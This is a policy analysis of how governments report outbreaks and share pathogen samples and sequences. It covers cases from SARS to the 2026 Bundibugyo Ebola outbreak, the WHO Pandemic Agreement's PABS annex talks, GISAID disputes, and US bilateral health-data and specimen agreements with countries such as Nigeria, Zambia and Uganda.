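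Chinese officials must have seen little risk in staying silent about SARS while few people outside Guangdong knew of the outbreak. The consequences came in April 2003, when WHO advised against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and the Chinese government dismissed its health minister. Penalties that come five months into an outbreak do little to encourage officials to report it in the first week. However, the outbreak helped persuade governments to adopt the 2005 International Health Regulations, which cover diseases that nobody has yet identified.

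COVID-19 became known faster. On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO's China office found the notice online, and WHO's system for monitoring public sources picked up a post about the outbreak on ProMED-mail, a network where health specialists share outbreak reports. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow.

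The virus's genome took longer to become public. At least one Chinese laboratory had sequenced it by 2 January, and the next day the national health authority barred laboratories from publishing results without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai finished its own sequence on 5 January, and Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, posted it online on 11 January. On 12 January, officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" and China released its official sequences. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Talwar and colleagues attribute a several-week delay in the global response to late local reporting.

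Outside detection had made it hard to hide an outbreak, but Chinese officials still controlled the details that other countries needed most. A government can therefore admit to an outbreak but withhold those details, an option the reporting model doesn't include. Scientists faced risks of their own, and the closure of Zhang's laboratory was a warning to others.

South African scientists identified a heavily mutated coronavirus variant and promptly reported it, telling WHO on 24 November 2021 and the public the next day. That evening the United Kingdom said it would ban flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which showed that it had already reached Europe when these governments restricted travel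 from the country that reported it. The United Kingdom lifted its restrictions on 15 December.

South African ministers complained that other countries were punishing them for good science. Another government could reasonably conclude that prompt reporting would not protect it from travel bans. But South Africa did report the variant, and probably could not have concealed it for long, because scientists in Botswana had already put sequences of it in a shared international database. A country whose neighbours did less sequencing would have had a better chance of concealing it.

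### Do feared barriers delay reports?

Governments have good reason to expect restrictions. The Regulations let a state go further than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and explains them, but they set no penalty for a state that ignores these conditions. Lencucha and Bandara cite a finding that over 30% of governments broke WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola outbreak. Canada, for example, restricted visas for people who had visited affected countries, which legal scholars judged a violation.

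It is harder to measure whether the fear of barriers delays reports. The African meningitis study is probably the best evidence, since reporting fell and rose as the incentives changed, but it measured only whether countries reported, not how quickly. Field epidemiologists have also described pressure to stay quiet, which fits the same explanation.

Another approach is to compare official reports with unofficial ones. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* measured the time gap between ProMED-mail and WHO reports from 2003 to 2009. It found that the gap was related to a country's civil liberties and level of human development, and that it had narrowed. The measure is useful because, once ProMED-mail has reported an outbreak, ignorance of it can't alone explain a government's silence. But the researchers used development and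 workforce data from a single year and couldn't tell whether secrecy or poor communications caused the gap. A sharp fall in the gap in 2003 may also have distorted the results. The study offers only indirect support for the idea that fear of trade losses delays reporting, because it didn't test the effect of that fear.

Part of the gap may be the time testing takes. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* points out that WHO usually needs a laboratory result and the government's consent before it can verify an outbreak. A WHO report might therefore be late because a ministry was reluctant to consent or because a laboratory was waiting for chemicals.

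### Are warnings getting faster?

Outbreak detection has become much faster since the 1990s. Chan and colleagues (2010) used WHO's published outbreak notices to estimate when each outbreak began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard of it. Between 1996 and 2009, the median time from an outbreak's start to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time from start to public communication fell from 40 days to 19.

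The follow-up study, which covered outbreaks up to 2014, found that progress had slowed and that the time to laboratory confirmation and WHO verification had shortened relatively little. Its explanation is that digital surveillance may have produced some of the early gains, while further gains depend on better local health services and public trust, which are expensive and slow to build. There is also less room for improvement once delays have halved.

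Both analyses include only outbreaks that WHO eventually verified and published. They miss outbreaks that governments successfully hid or that nobody noticed, so the true delays are probably longer. The figures also don't show how much the 2005 Regulations contributed to the fall in delays, because delays were already falling before the Regulations took effect and internet access was spreading over the same years.

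### Ebola in 2026

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) severely tested the system. It involved Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no licensed vaccine. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths in the DRC by 6 October.

WHO first learned of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from social media. According to WHO's *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026), its country office noticed reports on 5 May of severe illness and deaths around Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the northeast. National authorities notified WHO nine days later, on 14 May, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

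The virus had been spreading for much longer. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), an analysis by the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found it plausible that the virus jumped from animals to people in mid to late February. In August WHO's regional director said that genome sequencing also pointed to February, as allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reported. If those estimates are right, the time divides like this:

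| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Probable start to WHO's first signal | Mid to late February to 5 May | About 66 to 79 |
| First signal to official notification | 5 May to 14 May | 9 |
| Notification to emergency declaration | 14 May to 17 May | 3 |

About 85% of the time had passed before WHO saw any sign of the outbreak. The outbreak took roughly ten weeks to detect, whereas the 7-1-7 target, which Talwar and colleagues describe as increasingly common, allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify health authorities and seven to start responding.

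Much of that delay seems to have come from a failure to recognise the disease. Health workers mistook several early infections for malaria or typhus, which are far more common there. Even when they suspected Ebola, the provincial laboratory's standard test could not detect the Bundibugyo species, so 20 results came back negative before samples went to Kinshasa, the capital, where eight tested positive (WHO, 2026). Fighting in the region also slowed the transport of samples. WHO noted in its risk assessment that the authorities had been slow to verify the first signal, so politics may account for some of the nine days. There is little sign that fear of trade losses caused the ten-week delay before that.

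Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four other signals that BEACON, their open-access surveillance programme at Boston University, found in the DRC, Burundi and South Sudan in March and April. In each, patients had symptoms consistent with a viral haemorrhagic fever, and no one publicly reported a confirmed cause. In three of the four, initial tests were negative. One was a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, a province that the outbreak later reached. Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that these patients had Bundibugyo, and one cluster was far away in Kasaï. BEACON had asked publicly for more information. A verification request from WHO starts the 24-hour deadline, but governments have no legal duty to answer BEACON, and better scanning will achieve little if nobody has to follow up a negative test.

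WHO moved quickly once both governments had confirmed cases. The Director-General consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and declared the emergency before the Emergency Committee met, which WHO (2026) described as a first. For COVID-19, 30 days passed between Wuhan's notice and the declaration. The Director-General judged that the Ebola outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) shows that this assessment still stood in August. WHO also released $3.9 million from its contingency fund for the response within days.

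Uganda's experience resembled South Africa's. Uganda confirmed an imported Ebola case and declared an outbreak on 15 May. WHO advised all countries against travel and trade restrictions, but several imposed them. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) reports that the Director-General asked those countries in June to reconsider, because Uganda was reporting openly and the restrictions hurt its economy but did little to stop the virus. Days later Uganda criticised the restrictions, including those of the United States, according to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths.

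In October Uganda barred people who had been in the DRC from transiting through its territory. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) explains that two travellers had passed through Uganda and then tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria, so the decision had a clearer basis than a ban on a country that was controlling its outbreak. The health ministry also threatened to prosecute people who entered by unauthorised routes. WHO had warned in May that travel restrictions would push people towards those routes, where nobody screens them.

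## On what terms are pathogen samples and gene sequences shared?

A government can report an outbreak without sharing samples of the virus or its gene sequence. Laboratories abroad need one or the other before they can design tests and vaccines, but the International Health Regulations do not expressly require governments to share samples. Governments have therefore negotiated separate terms for sharing viruses, with a working system for pandemic influenza and an unfinished one for other diseases.

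### The influenza network and Indonesia's refusal

Flu viruses change so quickly that manufacturers have to update their vaccines almost every year. Since 1952 WHO has coordinated a network of laboratories that tracks the changes. National centres in well over 100 countries test samples from patients and send a selection of viruses to a few WHO collaborating centres, including those in Atlanta, London and Melbourne. These centres compare the viruses, and twice a year WHO recommends strains for the next vaccine. Laboratories in the network also prepare vaccine viruses, which are modified strains that grow well in production, and supply them to manufacturers.

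For decades, countries sent influenza viruses to WHO's surveillance network without a contract. WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)* describes the network as a "sharing of viruses, data and benefits", but a country that supplied a virus used to have no claim on a vaccine made from it.

By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The Indonesian government then learned that an Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which the company had obtained through the WHO network without Indonesia's permission. The world could make only limited amounts of flu vaccine, and rich countries had first claim to it, so Indonesians might have been unable to buy a vaccine made from an Indonesian virus. At the start of 2007, the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending H5N1 samples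 to WHO and claimed that the viruses belonged to Indonesia.

The refusal was dangerous because foreign laboratories received too few samples to tell whether H5N1 was adapting to people or becoming resistant to drugs. In 2007, 42 people in Indonesia caught the virus and 37 of them died. American officials argued that the Regulations required sharing, but the text did not clearly support them, and many developing countries sympathised with Indonesia. In May that year the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, agreed to negotiate new terms. The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened Indonesia's case, because rich countries had contracts for most of the vaccine, and the 78 million donated doses that WHO sent to 77 countries mostly arrived after the worst had passed.

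### The 2011 influenza framework

Governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework does not legally bind states, but it provides standard contracts that bind whoever signs them. Laboratories inside the network use one contract, which lets them pass viruses to each other and discourages them from seeking patents on the viruses. Companies outside the network sign a different contract with WHO before they receive a virus. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to accept at least two of six commitments:

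- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO
- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices
- donate antiviral drugs
- reserve antiviral drugs for WHO at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant licences without royalties

WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. Companies that use the network also make yearly payments, with a combined target of $28 million, half of what WHO estimated the network cost to run in 2010. They have paid well over $200 million since 2012. Most of the money goes to laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries, and WHO keeps some in reserve for a pandemic. WHO has estimated that its contracts would secure over 400 million doses of vaccine in a flu pandemic.

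The payments are an achievement, but companies have not yet had to deliver the promised doses because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. A contract may not secure those doses if the company's government blocks vaccine exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

The framework is also limited to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so WHO had no claim on any COVID-19 vaccine. It applies only to physical material, so a company that builds a virus from a published sequence does not need a contract.

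### Open databases and GISAID

Companies can often start work from a sequence alone, so database rules now matter about as much as laboratory contracts. The main open databases are GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. They exchange records through the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), and anyone can download the data without giving their name or accepting conditions.

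The case for open databases is that they speed up research and make results easier to check. Software can collect new sequences every night without anyone having to request permission, and other scientists can repeat an analysis on the same data. More than 500 scientists called for lower barriers to sharing coronavirus sequences, according to UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. The article explains that researchers who use data from GISAID, the largest database of virus sequences, cannot publish the full data alongside their results. Readers who want to check the work have to go back to GISAID.

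GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, opened its flu database in 2008 and later added other viruses. Access is free, but users have to register under their own names. They must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with anyone who has not registered. GISAID says that archives such as GenBank, by contrast, let people use data anonymously and do not protect submitters' rights. When a small laboratory uploads a sequence to an open database, a better-equipped team abroad may publish the analysis first. GISAID's terms offer the small laboratory credit, but they do not offer it vaccines or money.

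Those terms seem to persuade many countries to share. GISAID (2026) held 17.6 million coronavirus sequences at the end of January 2026 and calculated that the average country shared 90% of its sequences only there. This average gives the Bahamas, with 422 sequences, as much weight as the United States, which also puts millions in open databases. The share of all sequences found only in GISAID is therefore much lower. For early warning, though, the average across countries may be more useful, since a new variant could first appear in a country with few sequences. South African scientists found Botswana's Omicron sequences in GISAID within days.

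GISAID's management has been in dispute almost from the start. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* describes an early fight over who owned the flu database, between GISAID and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built it. *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic a dozen scientists complained to the journal *Science* of unexplained interruptions to their access and threatening legal letters. In March 2023 GISAID temporarily suspended some scientists who had analysed Chinese data relevant to the origin of COVID-19. *Science* reported the next month that GISAID might have cut off researchers for criticising it. GISAID denied retaliating, and the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database pledges clarity* reported that it had promised to be clearer about how it operates.

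The latest dispute involves Nextstrain, a project that maps how viruses evolve and spread. On 1 October 2025 GISAID stopped updating the bulk file of coronavirus sequences that Nextstrain had relied on since early 2020. *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025) reports that GISAID said its resources were limited and few people downloaded the regional data packages Nextstrain produced from the file. Bedford and Neher, who lead Nextstrain, replied that the file's main purpose was to update their public map of the virus's evolution. Nextstrain (2025) counted more than 36,000 visitors to that map in seven months. It also published emails that support its account of the file's purpose, since they show that the file predated the regional packages by over three months.

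GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends its decision to end four such feeds. It accuses one user of sharing login details and another of letting anonymous visitors download data on over 17 million viruses. All four users kept ordinary access. GISAID also offered to run Nextstrain's analyses itself, and says Nextstrain's developer welcomed the offer but never followed up. Bedford and Neher had objected that their methods change continually and that they wanted to keep their analyses separate from other people's. Outsiders can't easily judge the accusations, but GISAID writes the terms, investigates breaches and hears appeals, which is a weak arrangement for a service that so many governments depend on.

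By February 2026 GISAID had not restored the feed, and Bedford and Neher (2026) assumed in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that it would not do so. They still update a version of the map every week from open data, but it has geographical gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID.

Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* concludes that WHO should run a database with open but traceable access. The article also criticizes the open archives, which have almost no governance and depend on governments that could cut funding or block access. Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, offers a compromise by letting submitters restrict the use of their data for up to a year. It is still small and has postponed decisions about supporting the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system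 until governments agree on rules.

### Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is partly a response to wealthy countries buying most of the early vaccine supply during COVID-19. Slovakia unexpectedly forced a committee vote on the agreement, which passed 124 to none with 11 abstentions (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted*). The World Health Assembly adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

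Article 12 sets up the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system in outline. The adopted text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, "targeting 20%" of its real-time production. It must donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. The 10% is a firmer commitment than the 20%, because the reserved share allows some flexibility for the manufacturer's size and type of business.

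The amount of vaccine WHO receives depends on the definition of "participating manufacturer", which the agreement leaves to an annex. If participating companies make 60% of the world's vaccine, a 20% share gives WHO 12% of world production, at least half of it free. Even 20% of world production would be far less than low-income and lower-middle-income countries need, since about half of humanity lives there, though some of these countries, such as India, can make their own vaccines.

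Article 12 could also reduce delays caused by national permits. Countries are supposed to align their access laws with PABS, so that conflicting rules no longer apply to the pathogens it covers. But each government does this "as it deems appropriate", so some could keep slow permit systems.

None of this is in force. States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the PABS annex. The agreement will take effect 30 days after the sixtieth state ratifies it or joins by an equivalent step.

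Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and the Assembly gave them another year, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Governments met again in July, September and November. France's Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership for the November round, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

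That round ended without a finished annex. WHO announced on 13 November that governments still aimed to finish it for the May 2027 Assembly (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). WHO also elects its next leader that May, and Patnaik thinks the campaign will inevitably affect the talks (*Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, 2026).

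### What governments still dispute

The annex has to define which pathogens it covers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports for Third World Network that governments largely agreed in September to use both a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones. Most developed countries want the definition to cover pathogens "including" these two groups, which leaves room for others. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", which limits the definition to the two groups, because they want to know exactly what they are agreeing to share.

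Many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The International Health Regulations already set a 24-hour limit, but it applies to events that may threaten other countries. The PABS limit could also apply to a virus that scientists find in remote wildlife before it has infected anyone. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the European Union worries that a government might not report such a discovery because there is no active risk. Opponents of the PABS limit want a national risk assessment first. That seems reasonable for a virus found only in wildlife, but without a deadline the assessment could delay notification indefinitely. The Regulations give officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, although a newly discovered animal virus might need longer.

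Negotiators broadly agree that a country that detects a pathogen should assess the risk, notify WHO, and make samples and sequences available through designated institutions, with a permanent identifier attached to each. But governments have not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty. Countries that expect to supply pathogens are waiting to see which benefits they would get in return.

They particularly want benefits before a pandemic. The 20% commitment applies only in a pandemic emergency. For a lesser international emergency, Article 12 requires the annex to include benefit-sharing provisions, but describes them partly as "options". Of the eight international emergencies that WHO declared from 2009 to 2024, only swine flu and COVID-19 were pandemics, and flu has its own framework. The 2026 Ebola outbreak, which killed thousands of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo,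 would not have triggered the 20% commitment either.

Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an emergency of this kind, without promising vaccines and other health products in return. A delegate from a developing country told him that governments could not accept a duty to share on those terms. The objection is hard to answer, because an outbreak that stays local may be a disaster for the country that supplied the virus but do little harm elsewhere.

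Two proposals from July 2026 differ on who should hold samples and data. The Africa Group's "federated model" would keep them with national or regional institutions. Manufacturers would have to accept an access agreement with the relevant institution and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to gain access. Both models would use a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and databases that it recognises. The models also differ on whether users must register and whether they can download raw data, according to Buder.

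The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that a choice between open and restricted routes would be inconsistent with Article 12. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also has a practical point, because few companies will accept obligations if they can get the same sequence without them. But Article 12 requires negotiators to address both traceability and open access to data, so the text is less clear on this than the South Centre suggests.

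Governments also disagree about how much of the contracts to write in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts, according to Buder. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations on all users from the earliest stage of research. They warned that this could slow research, burden small companies and drive users away from the system. Alternatively, the annex could set binding minimum terms and WHO could negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. This would be more flexible, but WHO might have to negotiate during a pandemic, when the manufacturer has many other customers.

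In May 2026 the Assembly explicitly added legally binding contracts to the negotiators' task. This makes a purely voluntary system less likely but leaves the terms open. Almost every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round emphasised contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

### Will companies give benefits in return for access?

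PABS depends on companies wanting access enough to pay for it. Suppose a company can make a billion doses a year in a pandemic at $4 each and sell them all at $10. Donating 100 million doses would lose it $1 billion in sales, and selling another 100 million to WHO at $5 would lose it $500 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. Starting production a month later would mean about 83 million fewer doses, or $500 million less profit. On these invented numbers, signing is worthwhile only if it gets the company the virus at least three months sooner.

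During COVID-19, a company that refused to sign would have lost very little time. The coronavirus sequence was online 11 days after Wuhan announced the outbreak, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. Companies still needed virus samples for testing, but several countries soon had them.

Love (2026), writing for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that controlling access to a pathogen gives governments little reliable leverage, because several countries may hold the same one and each can share it with anyone. Love also argues that tying access to obligations obstructs the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines, and that tracking who used a particular sample or sequence may be technically impractical. The proposed identifiers could help trace a file, but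 a company might design a vaccine from a scientific paper or from hundreds of similar sequences, and it would be hard to prove which source it used.

Love would attach the obligations later, when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a pandemic product or sells it. By then a regulator knows the manufacturer and the product, and does not have to prove where the sequence came from. Scientists could use sequences freely, and a company whose research failed would owe nothing. Knowledge Ecology International had already pointed negotiators to the new high seas treaty, in which governments enforce benefit-sharing and the obligations begin with patents, product registration or sales, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

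But a government in the middle of a pandemic is unlikely to refuse a vaccine because the manufacturer has not donated enough to WHO. Companies would know this, so the law would have to impose the obligation beforehand and provide some penalty other than a ban, such as a fine. The law would also work best in the largest markets, whose governments bought vaccines ahead of everyone else during COVID-19. Developing countries have reason to doubt that these governments would enforce it against their own suppliers.

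This doubt is central to the case for binding contracts with WHO. A contract signed in advance would give WHO a claim against the company itself, so WHO would not have to rely on a rich government's goodwill. Namibia told the Assembly in May 2026 that people in developing countries had died while vaccines "sat unused in warehouses elsewhere", Health Policy Watch reported. Namibia objected to a text that would set duties for countries that supply pathogens but only "options" for those that supply benefits. Nigeria wanted technology transfer and licensing to be obligations too.

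Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, also answered the claim that companies can get sequences elsewhere. It said that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, Cullinan reports. This argument holds for companies that value legal certainty or need well-documented samples. It is less persuasive for a company that already has a usable sequence and faces a bill of $1.5 billion. The influenza framework is a better precedent for companies with a continuing need, because flu vaccine makers depend on WHO's network for new vaccine viruses every year. WHO has no comparable leverage over a company responding to one unexpected coronavirus.

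The South Centre proposes that countries' duties to share begin only once enough manufacturers have signed up. This would keep supplying countries from giving up their bargaining position for nothing, and would give governments that want pathogens a reason to press their companies to sign. But the threshold could delay the whole system if companies refused to sign.

The bargain also gives individual supplying countries only a weak incentive to share. Under Article 12, WHO would distribute the vaccines and other products according to public health risk and need. A country at the centre of an outbreak might well receive more because of its need, but a country with the same need would receive the same treatment even if it had withheld its samples. This is fair to patients, who don't control what their governments share, but the vaccines therefore do little to increase h, the help that a country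 can expect in return for sharing. Training, laboratory support or research partnerships for supplying countries could do more, and the agreement allows for them.

The biodiversity convention's Cali Fund offers another way to collect money. Payments depend on a company's earnings, so nobody has to trace a product to a particular sequence. A single company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million at the suggested rate of 0.1%, over 1,400 times what the fund had collected by October 2026. The schemes differ in what triggers the obligation and in whether companies can avoid it:

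| Scheme | When a company's obligation begins | Does anyone need to trace use? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework, vaccine contracts | When it receives a virus from the network | Yes, for physical samples | Yes, once signed |
| Africa Group's PABS model | When it seeks access to samples or data | Yes | Yes, under contract |
| Love's proposal | When it seeks authorisation or sells a product | No | Yes, if governments legislate |
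| Cali Fund | When it uses sequences and is large enough | No | No |

The Cali Fund avoids most of the tracking problem but has still raised almost nothing, which suggests that the lack of any obligation to pay matters more than what triggers a payment. The influenza payments, about $28 million a year, show that companies will contribute when they regularly need something in return. But neither scheme has had to secure vaccines during a pandemic, when a manufacturer's own government may want every dose.

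Governments could combine contracts with obligations at the point of sale. Before a pandemic, they could require companies to sign a contract with WHO as a condition of research funding or of authorisation for future pandemic products. The contract would take effect when a product went on sale, wherever the sequence came from, and researchers could keep using open databases. This would address much of the European Union's objection to burdens on early research. Supplying countries would still be giving up control of sequences in exchange for laws that other countries had not yet passed, so they might reasonably ask for the laws first.

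A system that relies only on controlling access to pathogens is weaker if companies can get them elsewhere. The United States, which was absent from the final talks on the Pandemic Agreement, has sought specimen-sharing terms in health agreements with individual countries. These terms could let US companies obtain pathogens outside PABS.

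## What happens when one state negotiates for health data country by country?

The United States began seeking these agreements in September 2025 under its America First Global Health Strategy. It had closed its main aid agency and announced its departure from WHO, so it needed another way to deliver health aid and learn of outbreaks. It offers each country funding, usually for five years, for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and disease surveillance. The American funding generally falls over that time, and the recipient promises to spend more of its own money. In return, the State Department asks for health data, early notice of outbreaks and pathogen specimens.

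Each deal has up to three parts. A legally non-binding memorandum of understanding (MOU) sets out the money and the targets. Separate agreements cover data and specimens. Bass published the State Department's model specimen agreement, which lasts 25 years, in *First look*. A country that signs must start sharing specimens and related data within five days of an American request, and the United States may pass them to ten American companies or other organisations. If a vaccine or drug comes "primarily" from those specimens, the country's request for it ranks "immediately behind" American domestic need. The United States promises only "best efforts" to supply it at no more than the American price, and does not have to share any specimens of its own.

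### Nigeria's agreement and Zambia's draft

On 19 December 2025, Nigeria signed the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025). The Zambian text, the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), is a draft that the campaign group Health GAP released in March 2026. Zambia later signed a revised version.

| Clause | Nigeria, signed | Zambia, draft |
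|---|---|---|
| Outbreak notice | Within 1 day, to "the statutory body" | Within 1 day, to the US government |
| Specimens and sequences | Sharing starts within 5 days of a US request | Within 5 days of detection |
| Length of specimen sharing | 5 years, renewable for 5 more | 25 years |
| Length of data sharing | 5 years, renewable for 5 more | 10 years |
| Audits | "Regulated" access, at up to 5% of sites, agreed by both sides | "Any data access", at up to 10% of sites, which the US may choose |
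| If the country does not share | Aid may change or end, after consultation | Aid may shrink or end, after 90 days to comply |

Nigeria's terms leave it more control, though perhaps less than it first appears. Under the MOU, a Nigerian committee approves specimen sharing case by case. But the specimen agreement does not mention the committee and, unlike the MOU, is a formal international agreement, so the five-day promise might prevail in a dispute.

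Nigeria also negotiated a better return than the model offers. The United States will "facilitate priority access" to products that come primarily from Nigerian specimens, arrange donations, credit Nigerian institutions and tell Nigeria which American organisations receive its specimens. But the specimen agreement no longer limits how many organisations can receive them. The promises of access and donations depend on available funds, and the donations can come out of Nigeria's existing aid. At a hypothetical price of $10 a dose, 20 million doses would take $200 million of the $237 million that the United States plans to give Nigeria for all health programmes in 2030.

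Very little of the money is specifically for outbreaks. Surveillance and outbreak response make up about 1% of the $2.08 billion planned for Nigeria, and 0.7% of the $1.01 billion in the Zambian draft. Spending on laboratories and data systems also helps with outbreaks, but much of the American bargaining power comes from paying to treat diseases that these countries already have.

### Who has signed and who has refused

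*Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed an MOU by September 2026. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia had refused the terms, mainly because of the demands for health data. Zimbabwe gave up talks on $350 million of aid, according to The Zimbabwean's *Rising anger over 'lop-sided' and 'immoral' US health funding pacts*. Zambia became the 36th signatory on 8 October, according to the list in *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* by Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group that has sued the State Department to obtain the agreements' texts.

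A country can sign an MOU without agreeing to share specimens. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) identified 11 countries, all African, with specimen agreements by the end of July. Kenya and Tanzania said they had not signed one. Kenya chose to test outbreak specimens jointly with the United States. It will also share data on request if its regulators approve and the data concern American-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

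Kenya's MOU was still challenged in court. A senator and a consumer federation argued that it threatened patients' privacy and that the government had bypassed parliament and the public, according to HealthTimes' *Zambia follows Zimbabwe in rejecting US health aid deal* (2026). The High Court halted the deal in December 2025, but in May 2026 it let the government go ahead while the case continued. Cullinan also reports a challenge in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), though the case her article links to concerns a wider strategic partnership with the United States. In Nigeria, a lawyer sued the government over its health deal in March.

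Accounts of Zambia differ largely because its position changed. Zambia had planned to sign the deal in December 2025, but in February 2026 its government said that part of it did not serve the country's interests. Several reports from that period list Zambia among the countries that had rejected the terms. The foreign minister said that Washington had agreed by 25 September to drop the disputed data provisions (Adegoke 2026, *Zambia is close to resolving $1.5B US health data dispute*). After the signing, the health minister said that Zambia would send the United States no specimens (Zimba 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact after removing data and specimen-sharing*). Individual patient records will also stay in Zambia, which will share only the data needed to monitor and evaluate the funded programmes (Al Mouahidi 2026, *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising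 data-sharing terms*).

Minerals were also part of the dispute. *Inside the Zambia Health Funding Agreement* (Gawel, 2026) quotes an American official who denied that any MOU mentioned critical minerals. That may be literally true, but the draft would have ended all the funding if Zambia did not accept a separate "Bilateral Compact" by 1 April 2026. According to *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026), the US embassy had already announced a plan to offer aid "in exchange for collaboration in the mining sector". The two governments have now separated health funding from minerals and are still negotiating over minerals.

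Holding out does not seem to have reduced Zambia's aid. The United States promised $1.52 billion in October, about 50% more than in the draft, although the totals may not cover the same items. But Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, and a country with less to offer might not do as well.

### Uganda's choice

Uganda signed in December 2025. Its data agreement, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained, gives the United States direct, real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, including the central health database, laboratory data and the system that manages patients' electronic records. In exchange Uganda can receive up to $1.7 billion over five years. The agreement calls for aggregated data without names or other identifying details. It allows sensitive personal data to go to the United States only if the patients consent, there is an international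 health emergency, and no other way is quick and accurate enough.

The State Department wants the data partly to check that the clinics and medicines Congress funds reach patients. That concern is reasonable, since in 2025 the United States cut $50 million a year from Zambia's health aid over what it called "systemic theft" of donated supplies. American officials also argue that the older HIV programme wasted money by running its own databases alongside national ones. The State Department told ProPublica that the agreements cover only the kinds of anonymised data that countries have shared for years, and that all sharing follows national law.

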